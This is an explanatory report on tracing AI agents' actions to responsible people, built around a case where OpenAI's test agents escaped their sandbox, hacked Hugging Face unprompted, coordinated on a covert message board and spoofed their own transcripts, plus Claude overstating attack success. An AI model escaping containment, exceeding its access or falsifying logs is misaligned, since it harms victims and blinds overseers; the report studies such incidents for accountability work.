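# Keeping the actions of AI agents traceable to the people behind them

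## What does it mean to attribute an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions, such as calling online services or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. People and companies use agents to search the web, buy goods, write code and answer customers, and a single task often passes through several firms' systems. Attributing an agent's action means linking it to the agent that took it and to the person or organisation answerable for it. Within one company's network, this is mostly a matter of keeping records. It is harder across companies because the action passes through intermediaries, such as a platform, a tool or another agent, and each keeps only its own part of the record or none at all.

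*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a flight booking that goes wrong. The paper is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but cannot tell from the ticket which agent was at fault. The user's own agent may have left the price limit out of its request, the agency's agent may have substituted a more expensive fare, or the airline's agent may have issued the wrong ticket.

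### The parties behind one action

More parties stand behind that ticket than the three agents. The right-hand column gives one plausible way of filling the roles.

| Party | Role | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | An AI laboratory |
| Model provider | Hosts the model and holds the account behind each call to it | The same laboratory, or a cloud firm |
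| Operator | Sets up and runs an agent | The maker of the user's assistant; the agency; the airline |
| User | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The traveller |
| Agent instance | One running copy of an agent, with its own history, memory and tools | The copy that handled this traveller's request |
| Sub-agent | An agent that another agent calls | The agency's agent, from the traveller's side |
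| Tool | Software that the agent calls directly where it runs | A currency converter |
| Receiving service | The remote system where the action takes effect | The airline's ticketing system |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, hosts it and operates the agent. With HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, the roles are split among several organisations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, describes a Breeze agent as a joint product, in which HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the underlying models and the customer fills in the templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of the platform, and those customers have no way to inspect the model.

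Writers on the subject also divide the roles differently. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which can mean the model provider, the operator or both. The difference matters to an investigator because the provider and the operator hold different records. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a model provider can log what went into the model, what came out and which account paid for it, but does not see what the agent then did in the world. The service receiving the agent's requests sees those requests but not the model calls behind them. The paper argues that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use many of the same accounts and networks, but the evidence is split between different parties.

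The instance is the least familiar item in the table. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a running process on a computer, because many copies of one program can run at once, each doing something different. For example, two travellers may use the same assistant on the same day, with one instance booking a business class seat and the other an economy seat. A record that names the product but not the instance cannot show which instance made which booking.

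### Four questions that people run together

Attributing an AI agent's action can mean identifying which software acted, who runs it, who authorised the action, or who is legally answerable for it. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all four.

The software behind an action can be identified at three levels. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools) and the workload (the process running at a given moment on a particular machine). The same model can underlie both a traveller's agent and an airline's, so naming the model does little to show which agent acted. A certificate for the workload is more precise, but it only establishes that a trusted process was running and doesn't guarantee anything about what the process did next.

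The operator is the person or organisation that runs the software and can switch the agent off, preserve its logs and reply to a complaint. Chocron and colleagues define "agent attribution" only as identifying the operator. In the flight case this is the easy part, because everyone knows the names of the agency and the airline, but knowing them doesn't bring the traveller any closer to a refund.

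Authority is a separate matter. Otsuka and colleagues call it delegated identity, a grant that traces back to a person or organisation and should get narrower at each handover. The traveller gave authority to buy a cheap ticket. If the software turned that into permission to charge a card up to some limit, and the business-class fare fell below the limit, the purchase would pass every technical check but still be outside what the traveller had agreed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same point about security software that restricts an agent to a list of files, network destinations and credentials. An agent can stay within the list and still exceed the legal authority granted by its principal, the person it acts for.

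Technical records can supply facts about an AI agent's action, but they do not settle who is legally answerable for it. An agent has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on one or more people or organisations. Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that when an employee uses an agent at work, the managers who review its actions and the company may share the responsibility. Courts and legislatures decide how to divide it.

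### Why an address, a browser name or a key is not enough

Website owners and investigators already have three clues to hand, and each is weaker than it looks.

An IP address is the number that identifies a connection on the internet. It can change from day to day, and several users can share one. An agent running in a rented data centre shows the data centre's address, which belongs to neither the operator nor the user. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied had published stable browser names and address ranges that websites could check. Six others used browser names like Chrome's and worked from home or local addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's.

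The browser name, or User-Agent, is a line of text that a program sends with each request to a website. The sender can write anything there, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) notes that it carries no cryptographic guarantee. Even an accurate name may identify a different company from the one whose chatbot uses the page. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put unique strings on web pages and looked for them in chatbots' answers. The strings that appeared in answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, came through a visitor named Bravebot, a third party's search crawler. Other chatbots collected pages under generic names.

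Sites can also look for identifying signs in the traffic itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined six web agents and found that 89% of requests from one of them, Browser Use, broke the rules for a group of technical fields in ways that requests from people's browsers and ordinary bots don't. These violations are decent evidence of which software acted, but they don't identify the operator, because Browser Use is open source and anyone can run it.

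An API key comes closest. It is a secret string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs send it with every request, so the service can trace each request to an account. But Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *IDs for AI Systems* that such keys identify a user or a device and cannot follow an entity from one service to the next. They also don't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Many organisations run their agents on shared keys (45.6% in a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues), so a service's log shows the same customer whichever agent acted. In the flight case, the airline's log would accurately show the agency's key, but this would not establish what the traveller's agent had asked the agency for.

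### Hashes, keys and signatures

Stronger evidence must be something an intermediary cannot alter or forge without detection. Most proposals rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

In a toy version simple enough for a pocket calculator, the traveller's order is the single word "economy". The hash is calculated by numbering the letters of the alphabet from a = 1 to z = 26, adding up the numbers for the letters in the word, and keeping the remainder after division by 33. "Economy" adds up to 90, so its hash is 24. The traveller's secret key is the number 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the order, the traveller's phone raises 24 to the 7th power and keeps the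 remainder after division by 33, which is 18. The phone then sends the word and the signature 18 together.

The airline knows only the public key. Its computer raises the signature, 18, to the 3rd power, gets 5,832, and divides by 33. The remainder is 24, which matches the hash of "economy". If the agency's agent had changed the word to "business", the letters would add up to 108 and the hash would be 9. The signature would still yield 24, so the check would fail.

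The toy example is easy to break. It has only 33 possible hashes, and anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the secret key. Real systems use the same logic, but with hashes that have 2²⁵⁶ possible values and, in this type of signature, numbers hundreds of digits long.

Signatures would have helped an investigator trace the bad booking, but they would not have stopped it. The agency's agent could have discarded the traveller's order and signed a new one for business class with the agency's own key, and the airline's check would have succeeded. However, as long as someone kept both signed orders, an investigator could see that the agency received an order for economy and sent one for business, and the agency would struggle to deny sending the second.

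A signature ties a message to a key holder, and further records have to tie that holder to a legal person and to the software in use. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe identifiers that an agent's owner derives from a public key, so that whoever holds the secret key can prove control of the identifier. They warn that an owner could register a valid identifier, build a good reputation under it, and then swap in a different model without telling anyone, while the key kept working. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. A website can confirm from the signature that a request came from that agent, but not which of OpenAI's customers was behind it.

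### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tracing an action to a person "thin" identity and argues that law will also need a "thick" kind. In its opening story, set in 2030, a householder accepts a Claude agent's offer to speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with a cluster of small Qwen agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home internet has been using neighbours' networks, including a defence contractor's. The logs show that something named "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection. Nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

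Thin identity would tie each of those acts to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity would sort the AI systems themselves into separate, lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law could penalise the unit that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues want this because owners cannot foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. When a shop worker commits a crime, the law can punish the worker as well as the employer, and they want the same option for AI. But the boundaries between units would have to be right for penalties to work. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is punished for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, this will never deter Betty. The boundaries are hard to find with AI because copies multiply and vanish, models from different companies work as a group, and an agent's parts can change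 one by one until nothing of the original is left.

Whether the law should impose sanctions on software at all is disputed. Arbel and colleagues themselves quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. The traveller's refund depends on which company's agent changed the order, which is a thin question, and not on how that dispute is resolved. Some counting of agents is still necessary, because an investigator who confuses two of them will blame the wrong owner. Separate records for each instance are enough for this, without determining what an agent's goals are.

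### Where the proposals for agent IDs came from

The current proposals go back to Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his colleagues. Their January 2024 paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggested marking an agent's outputs with an identifier, such as a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to a website. The identifier could point to a particular agent or only show that an agent was involved.

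*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June 2024 and moved the identifier down to the individual instance. It compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and links to its maintenance and incident history. Chan and colleagues listed three attacks that such an ID must withstand: altering it in transit, forging one in another's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Signatures protect against forgery. Using a genuine ID on the wrong instance is harder to prevent, because the ID has to be bound to what the instance sends. They recommended only limited experiments and thought that services should keep admitting agents without IDs.

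In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025), Chan and colleagues distinguished an agent's ID from what they called identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a legal person. They compared this to number plates, which everyone can see, while a registry holds the link to the driver. Binding need not make a name public. They suggested that a trusted intermediary might hold the name and release it when someone has a legitimate claim.

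Later designs differ on how much they reveal about the person behind an agent. *AICID* (2026), a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, gives each system a permanent number and a public profile with a link to its human operator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on a national identity layer for agents in China, starts from the concern that a person or small firm running an agent has good reason not to reveal its legal identity to every platform the agent uses. Harmful behaviour by agents must also be detected and remedied, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judged the infrastructure for this to be less mature than that for identification.

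## How was the Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the intruder got in but did not identify who was responsible. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know which AI model the agents used, or whether the attacker had misused a model provider's service or was running a freely downloadable model. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

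OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Some got out through Artifactory, an internal store from which OpenAI let them install software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for material about the test. Nobody had told them to do this, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was not aware of it. OpenAI had trained and hosted the models and operated the agents, and no outside customer was involved, so there was only one organisation to identify.

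### From lockout to identification

The earliest action that Hugging Face later reconstructed took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. By 11 July, agents were running commands on its servers. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the agents out and contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to cut off their access to a rented Modal machine they had been using as a base.

OpenAI described the events of the following week in a technical report published on 26 August. On 17 July, after reading the announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July its own security software flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory, and staff connected this to an ExploitGym run but did not yet see a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had been storing in somebody else's account at a company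 the report calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence than the credentials, which two unrelated intruders could both have stolen or found.

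### What each party could see

While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the rented machine at Modal. It matched these with logs from its own servers to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction at length. Nearly every identity in it belonged to somebody else, so an investigator who followed the account names would have arrived at several innocent people. The agents had logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and the machine at Modal belonged to one of Modal's customers. To control the servers they had taken over, the agents left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, where a script looked for new ones every five seconds.

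Some traces also pointed to OpenAI. On 10 July, Hugging Face had rejected requests from some of the agents as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its address would not have looked unusual.

Even with the logs, it was easy to misidentify the intermediaries. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had to amend its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself. One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the internet. The program was labelled CyberGym, the name of another security test. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a further correction on 30 July explained that an unknown third party had set up the program and given it that label.

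OpenAI had the other half of the evidence in its transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning, and in the messages agents had left for one another in Artifactory. It had also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that when Artifactory broke down in early July, the people who handled the incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The records that could identify the source of the attack existed throughout it, but nobody was comparing them with anything outside the company.

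Each company's first public account covered mainly the part of the attack it could see. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two accounts described materially different attacks. OpenAI described stolen credentials, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report shows that both were steps in one attack. The agents used exposed credentials to get into the platform, then uploaded datasets that tricked its servers into revealing more.

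### Which agents took part?

Knowing that OpenAI ran the agents was not enough to tell which agent had done what. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, each meant to work alone. It invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model, so identifying the model did little to narrow the search.

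The message board did not reliably record who wrote each message. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential. After it withdrew that credential in July, the agents found that they could post messages by creating folders, which required no login. They signed these messages with names they chose themselves. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task took a name that also began with PHASEONE, and the investigators at first thought the word referred to a phase of a project.

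They could sort this out because OpenAI had kept a separate transcript for each run. To find which agent wrote a message, they searched the transcripts for the action that created it. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts and were unsure whether each name always referred to the same agent. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, which let them trace almost any message to its author.

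The agents ran into the same problem. On 13 July one of them admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and they signed 429 of the more than 60,000 messages on the board. But nothing outside the board tied any of these keys to a particular run.

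The figure of 700 is an estimate, partly because the transcripts also had weaknesses. They did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Resets had erased parts of many transcripts. At least 96 contained false entries, because agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had also delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making mistakes.

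It also covers very different kinds of involvement, and no single agent carried out the intrusion from start to finish. PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some and posted them, and the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return files. A third agent reproduced the method and shared it. That afternoon a fourth, JAN183411, ran its own commands on the servers. Some agents only read data that others had already taken, and at least one recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

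This made little practical difference to Hugging Face, because all the agents traced back to OpenAI. On a commercial service, 1,200 agents might be acting for hundreds of customers, and an investigator would need to know which agent found the credentials and which used them.

The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for all of this evidence. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine, chose what data to provide and could redact non-public information from their report. One reader, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to get access to future incidents. The investigators acknowledged the pressure and stood by their conclusions. The objection applies more strongly to the account of which agents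 took part, which relies almost entirely on records that OpenAI supplied, than to the conclusion that OpenAI's agents were responsible, which Hugging Face's own evidence supports.

### Who finds out first?

Hugging Face discovered the break-in but depended on the operator to learn who was behind it. The victims in two other cases were in a weaker position.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to a November report in the Australian publication Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Hugging Face could close the security hole and warn its users before it knew whose agents had attacked it, but a victim that has not noticed a breach can do neither until somebody tells it, which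 took about three months in the Medicare case.

In the third case, the investigation began with the model provider. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that had used its Claude model to attack roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts involved and notified affected organisations. It could do this because the attackers' instructions to Claude passed through its systems. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed.

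Even so, a provider can't always establish from its own logs who was behind an attack or whether it succeeded. Anthropic concluded that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but it did not publicly name the people behind the accounts. It also found that Claude sometimes overstated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic's logs contained Claude's claim of a successful break-in, but confirming it required the target's records.

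### Are human intruders any easier to trace?

A sceptic could say that none of this is unique to AI, since human intruders also use stolen passwords and other people's machines. Hugging Face concluded that a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses, in a passage that skybrian excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The two companies also connected the intrusion to OpenAI through ordinary investigation. Within a week of the lockout, they had done so by comparing credentials, a server name and a storage account, without any special identifier for agents. An identifier that agents present voluntarily would probably not have helped, since these agents were already using other people's credentials.

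Much of this is right, and it counts against treating agent IDs as a defence against break-ins. But the quick result owed a good deal to luck. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own network. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that alert, it might have taken much longer to look. OpenAI then admitted its role within a day of making the connection. Another operator might have kept quiet, since such an admission exposes a company to legal claims, such as the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November.

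The number of actions also made the investigation harder. Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 of them by hand and had to use AI. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days of work at OpenAI. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines, so a week-long investigation, though it may be quick for an investigation, is far too slow to help stop an attack of that kind.

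The person responsible for a human break-in usually knows what they have done, but when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. If Hugging Face had asked, OpenAI might well have honestly denied involvement. There was no routine way for a victim to send technical clues to the companies that run or host agents, or for those companies to search their records for a match. One proposal is to plant a canary, a distinctive signal, where an intruding agent will read it, so that a model provider can look for it in its logs.

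## What did serial numbers on medicines achieve?

Medicine makers, wholesalers and pharmacies have spent more than a decade building the kind of routine for comparing records that Hugging Face and OpenAI lacked. A pack of tablets may pass through several wholesalers between the factory and the patient, and each firm knows first-hand only whom it bought the pack from and sold it to. Counterfeiters exploit this by selling fake packs to a firm in the middle, which passes them on with the real ones. The United States and the European Union responded with serialization, which gives every package its own number so that a wholesaler or pharmacist can check it individually. The two systems use the number differently and have different weak points.

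### A record at every sale, or a check at each end

The US system comes from the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 (DSCSA). Each package carries a product identifier (U.S. Code, 2014), which gives the product code, serial number, lot number (for the production batch) and expiry date, both in a barcode and in print beside it.

When a manufacturer sells bottles to a wholesaler, it must send electronic data listing every bottle's identifier, along with a declaration called a transaction statement. Under the U.S. Code, the seller declares, among other things, that it received the same paperwork from the previous owner, did not knowingly ship a suspect product and did not knowingly provide false information. The wholesaler keeps these records and sends its own data and statement to the next buyer, and so on down to the pharmacy.

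The seller gives the buyer a record at every sale, but firms check a package against the manufacturer's own list of numbers only in certain situations. A wholesaler must make this check before reselling a package that a customer has returned, and a wholesaler or pharmacy must make it when investigating a suspect product. No central database holds a package's whole route, so when regulators want to trace one, each firm must produce its own record of the sale, and investigators link these records back to the manufacturer.

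Until 27 November 2023, ten years after the Act, the U.S. Code also required the paperwork to include a transaction history, a list of all earlier sales that each seller copied and passed on. The change matters for the HIV-medicine case below because a dishonest seller who writes out the whole history can invent the sales before its own.

The EU system comes from the Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the detailed rules, which took effect in February 2019. The manufacturer prints a barcode containing much the same information as the American one and seals the pack so that opening it leaves a trace. The serial number has up to 20 random characters, and a forger's chance of guessing a valid one must be below one in ten thousand. Before the pack goes on sale, the company that holds the medicine's licence uploads the number to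 a shared repository, where it is marked "active".

The pharmacist scans the barcode when dispensing the medicine. If the repository contains the same product code and serial number, and the number is still active, the pack passes and the pharmacist retires the number, so any later pack with that number will fail. If the number is missing or already retired, an alert appears on the pharmacist's screen, and the pharmacist must withhold the pack and inform the authorities. A pharmacy that retires a number by mistake can reactivate it, but only within ten days, at the same premises, and if no patient has received the pack.

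Wholesalers in the EU check only higher-risk packs, mainly those that customers return and those that come from a wholesaler with no direct link to the manufacturer or licence holder. This reduces the work, but it means the repository doesn't record a pack's route. The EU system is good for checking whether a number is real and unused, but much less useful for finding out who put a bad pack on the market, which the American records are meant to show.

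### The American timetable

The Act gave the industry ten years to move to electronic tracing of individual packages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the early stages in its *DSCSA Webinar October 2021* (2021) and has since postponed the last stage several times.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Firms begin passing on records for each lot, on paper or electronically |
| 2018 | Firms can begin checking individual packages by serial number |
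| 27 November 2023 | Deadline for electronic, package-level tracing; a one-year "stabilisation period" without enforcement begins |
| 27 November 2024 | Stabilisation period ends; temporary exemptions begin for firms that have started connecting their systems |
| 27 May 2025 | Exemption ends for manufacturers and repackagers |
| 27 August 2025 | Exemption ends for wholesalers |
| 27 November 2025 | Exemption ends for larger pharmacies and other dispensers |
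| 27 November 2026 | Original end of the exemption for small dispensers |
| 27 November 2027 | New end of the exemption for small dispensers |

FDA staged the exemptions because of bad data. It explained in its *DSCSA Exemptions* letter (2024) that firms had connected their systems but were struggling with missing or erroneous records. They could not always fix these without significantly delaying deliveries, including those of medicines already in short supply. FDA did not say how often the errors occurred, so there is no official American figure to compare with the European ones.

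The extension for small dispensers came on 6 August 2026 and applies automatically, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. It covers companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. According to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, the agency wanted time to finish a study of whether small dispensers can cope, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. More than 500 of them answered its survey. They still have to buy from authorised firms, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction records, as the pharmacists' association NCPA reminded its members in *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026). But thirteen years after the Act, the final handover in the chain can still happen without the electronic data.

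### Millions of alerts and very few fakes

Europe started checking sooner but had a different problem. At first, about 6% of all scans produced an alert, according to GMP Publishing's *FMD alerts in 2020*, and many of these alerts were false. One main cause was that manufacturers had not uploaded all their serial numbers, so genuine packs looked like fakes.

The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the industry body that runs the system's central hub, warned that even a 3% rate of false alerts could cause shortages of up to 2,000 products. EMVO wanted pharmacies to keep dispensing packs that triggered false alerts until the rate had fallen at least a hundredfold, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

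The rate fell to 0.08% in December 2025, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, less than half its January 2023 level but still above EMVO's target of 0.05%. Some countries did much worse than the average. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) gives rates between 0.16% and 1.17% for seven of them in March 2024. The usual causes were wrongly uploaded data, faulty scanners and pharmacies retiring the same pack twice.

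The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% would mean about 11 million alerts a year. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) confirmed 11 cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and the Commission's 2024 report. That count covers only medicines licensed for the whole EU, and a single case can involve many packs. Still, a pharmacist who sees an alert can be almost certain that the pack is genuine.

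Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they dispensed packs without retiring the serial numbers, because scanning set off so many alerts that seemed false. Pharmacies and hospitals were failing to retire the numbers on 26% of packs in September 2023, and on about 10% by December 2025. In March 2024, six countries still allowed pharmacists to dispense a pack after an alert. *Assessing knowledge, attitudes, and practices and demand-side interventions* cites a survey in Ireland in which 80.4% of pharmacists thought the checks made patients wait longer and 34.6% thought they worsened shortages.

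It is hard to tell whether the system has reduced counterfeiting. The Commission believes the system makes it harder to get fakes into legal pharmacies, but concluded that nobody could yet assess the effect firmly. There was no consistent count of fakes from before the system started, and every national authority that answered the consultants' survey thought its legal supply chain had already been safe. Most known fakes turn up outside the legal chain, often on unauthorised websites, where nobody scans the packs.

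### The HIV medicines with invented histories

In August 2020 a pharmacy in California reported that a patient had returned a bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine made by Gilead Sciences, with the wrong pills inside. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from the distributor Safe Chain Solutions. More complaints followed, and Gilead sued Safe Chain and dozens of other firms and individuals. Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022) reports that Safe Chain and several other defendants denied ever knowingly selling counterfeits.

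Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) alleges that counterfeiters collected genuine empty bottles, filled some of them with other pills and glued on a copy of the foil seal. In the bottles Gilead tested, the pills were most often quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and one patient who took them reported being unable to speak or walk. Each bottle came with a transaction history, or pedigree, that traced it back to a sale by Gilead. Gilead put the total at 85,247 bottles over two years, according to pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network*. Only a limited number of complaints concerned the wrong pills, but Gilead alleged that all the bottles had false pedigrees.

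Many of the pedigrees were poor forgeries. One that Safe Chain gave to a Maryland pharmacy in January 2021 listed a sale from Gilead to a firm called Gentek, which then sold the bottle to Safe Chain. Gilead sells its HIV medicines to only sixteen authorised distributors in the United States and lists them on its website. Gentek was not among them, so a buyer could have found the problem in a few minutes.

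The following month Safe Chain sent Gilead a different pedigree for the same sale. This one began with an extra step, in which Gilead had supposedly sold the bottle to Drogueria Betances, an authorised distributor in Puerto Rico, which had then sold it to Gentek. Nothing in the document itself looked wrong, but Gilead's sales records showed that it had never sold that lot to Drogueria Betances, and Drogueria Betances confirmed that Gentek was not its customer. Metadata in the two PDF files showed that Safe Chain had created the first on the day of the sale and the second six weeks later.

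Patients exposed the fakes when they opened the bottles. The pedigrees became useful only later, once Gilead could compare them with records that the suspected forgers did not control. Getting the pedigrees took months. Gilead says it asked for the California pedigree at least five times before Safe Chain produced it in February 2021, and that in the meantime Safe Chain bought over 8,000 more bottles of Gilead's HIV medicines from Gentek.

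Defenders of serialization can fairly reply that this case did not test the finished American system. The rules at the time required only a history for each lot, which could be on paper. Under the current rules, an investigator would ask Drogueria Betances directly for its record of selling that bottle, so Gentek would have no chance to write the record itself. If somebody had a reason to ask, that would have exposed the invented sale much sooner.

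Checking the serial number might not have exposed a refilled bottle. The bottles appeared to be genuine, so a serial number on an original label would be genuine too. The American check establishes only whether the manufacturer assigned that number to a package, so a refilled bottle would pass. An EU pharmacist who scanned the same bottle would have seen an alert, as long as the pharmacy that dispensed the original tablets had retired the number.

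In July 2023 a judge refused to lift asset freezes on two of the other defendants. In the ruling, reported by Pharmaceutical Processing World, the judge found that even a genuine medicine is counterfeit if its pedigree is false. Safe Chain settled in February 2024. The settlement bars it from buying certain Gilead products, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*.

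### The Ozempic pens with copied numbers

In October 2023 the EMA warned that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had received fake pens labelled as Ozempic, a diabetes medicine that was in short supply. The packs had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. The counterfeiters had copied the batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs.

A scan revealed that the Ozempic pens were fake, because the repository listed their serial numbers as inactive. *L’EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023), from France's medicines regulator ANSM, confirms that this triggered the alert. The pens also looked different from real ones. EMA found no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed one.

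This is the EU system's best-known success, but the pens still got quite far into the supply chain. British regulators found some at two wholesalers, which had bought them from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, according to Fierce Pharma's *EU, UK authorities crack down on fake versions of Novo Nordisk's Ozempic*. German and Austrian authorities cited the wholesalers involved in their countries for not following required procedures. An alert could stop a pen from going further, but regulators and the police had to find out who had made it.

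The counterfeiters also made the fakes easy to detect by using numbers that were no longer active. If they had copied one active number onto 100 fake packs, all 100 could have passed a wholesaler's routine check, which does not retire the number. The first pack to reach a pharmacy, fake or genuine, would also have passed, and the pharmacist would have retired the number. The other 100 packs, including the genuine one if it was still unsold, would have failed only after that. If a pharmacist had handed out the first pack without scanning it, the number would have stayed active for the next.

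### Four tests for an identifier

These cases suggest four things to check about any identifier, including the signed web requests that some AI agents now send.

A serial number's usefulness depends partly on whether anybody compares it with a live record. Checks against Gilead's sales records and the EU repository exposed fakes that looked convincing on paper, because the forgers could not edit either record. For an agent, a live record would need to show who is answerable for the identifier today, and whether that person or organisation has withdrawn it.

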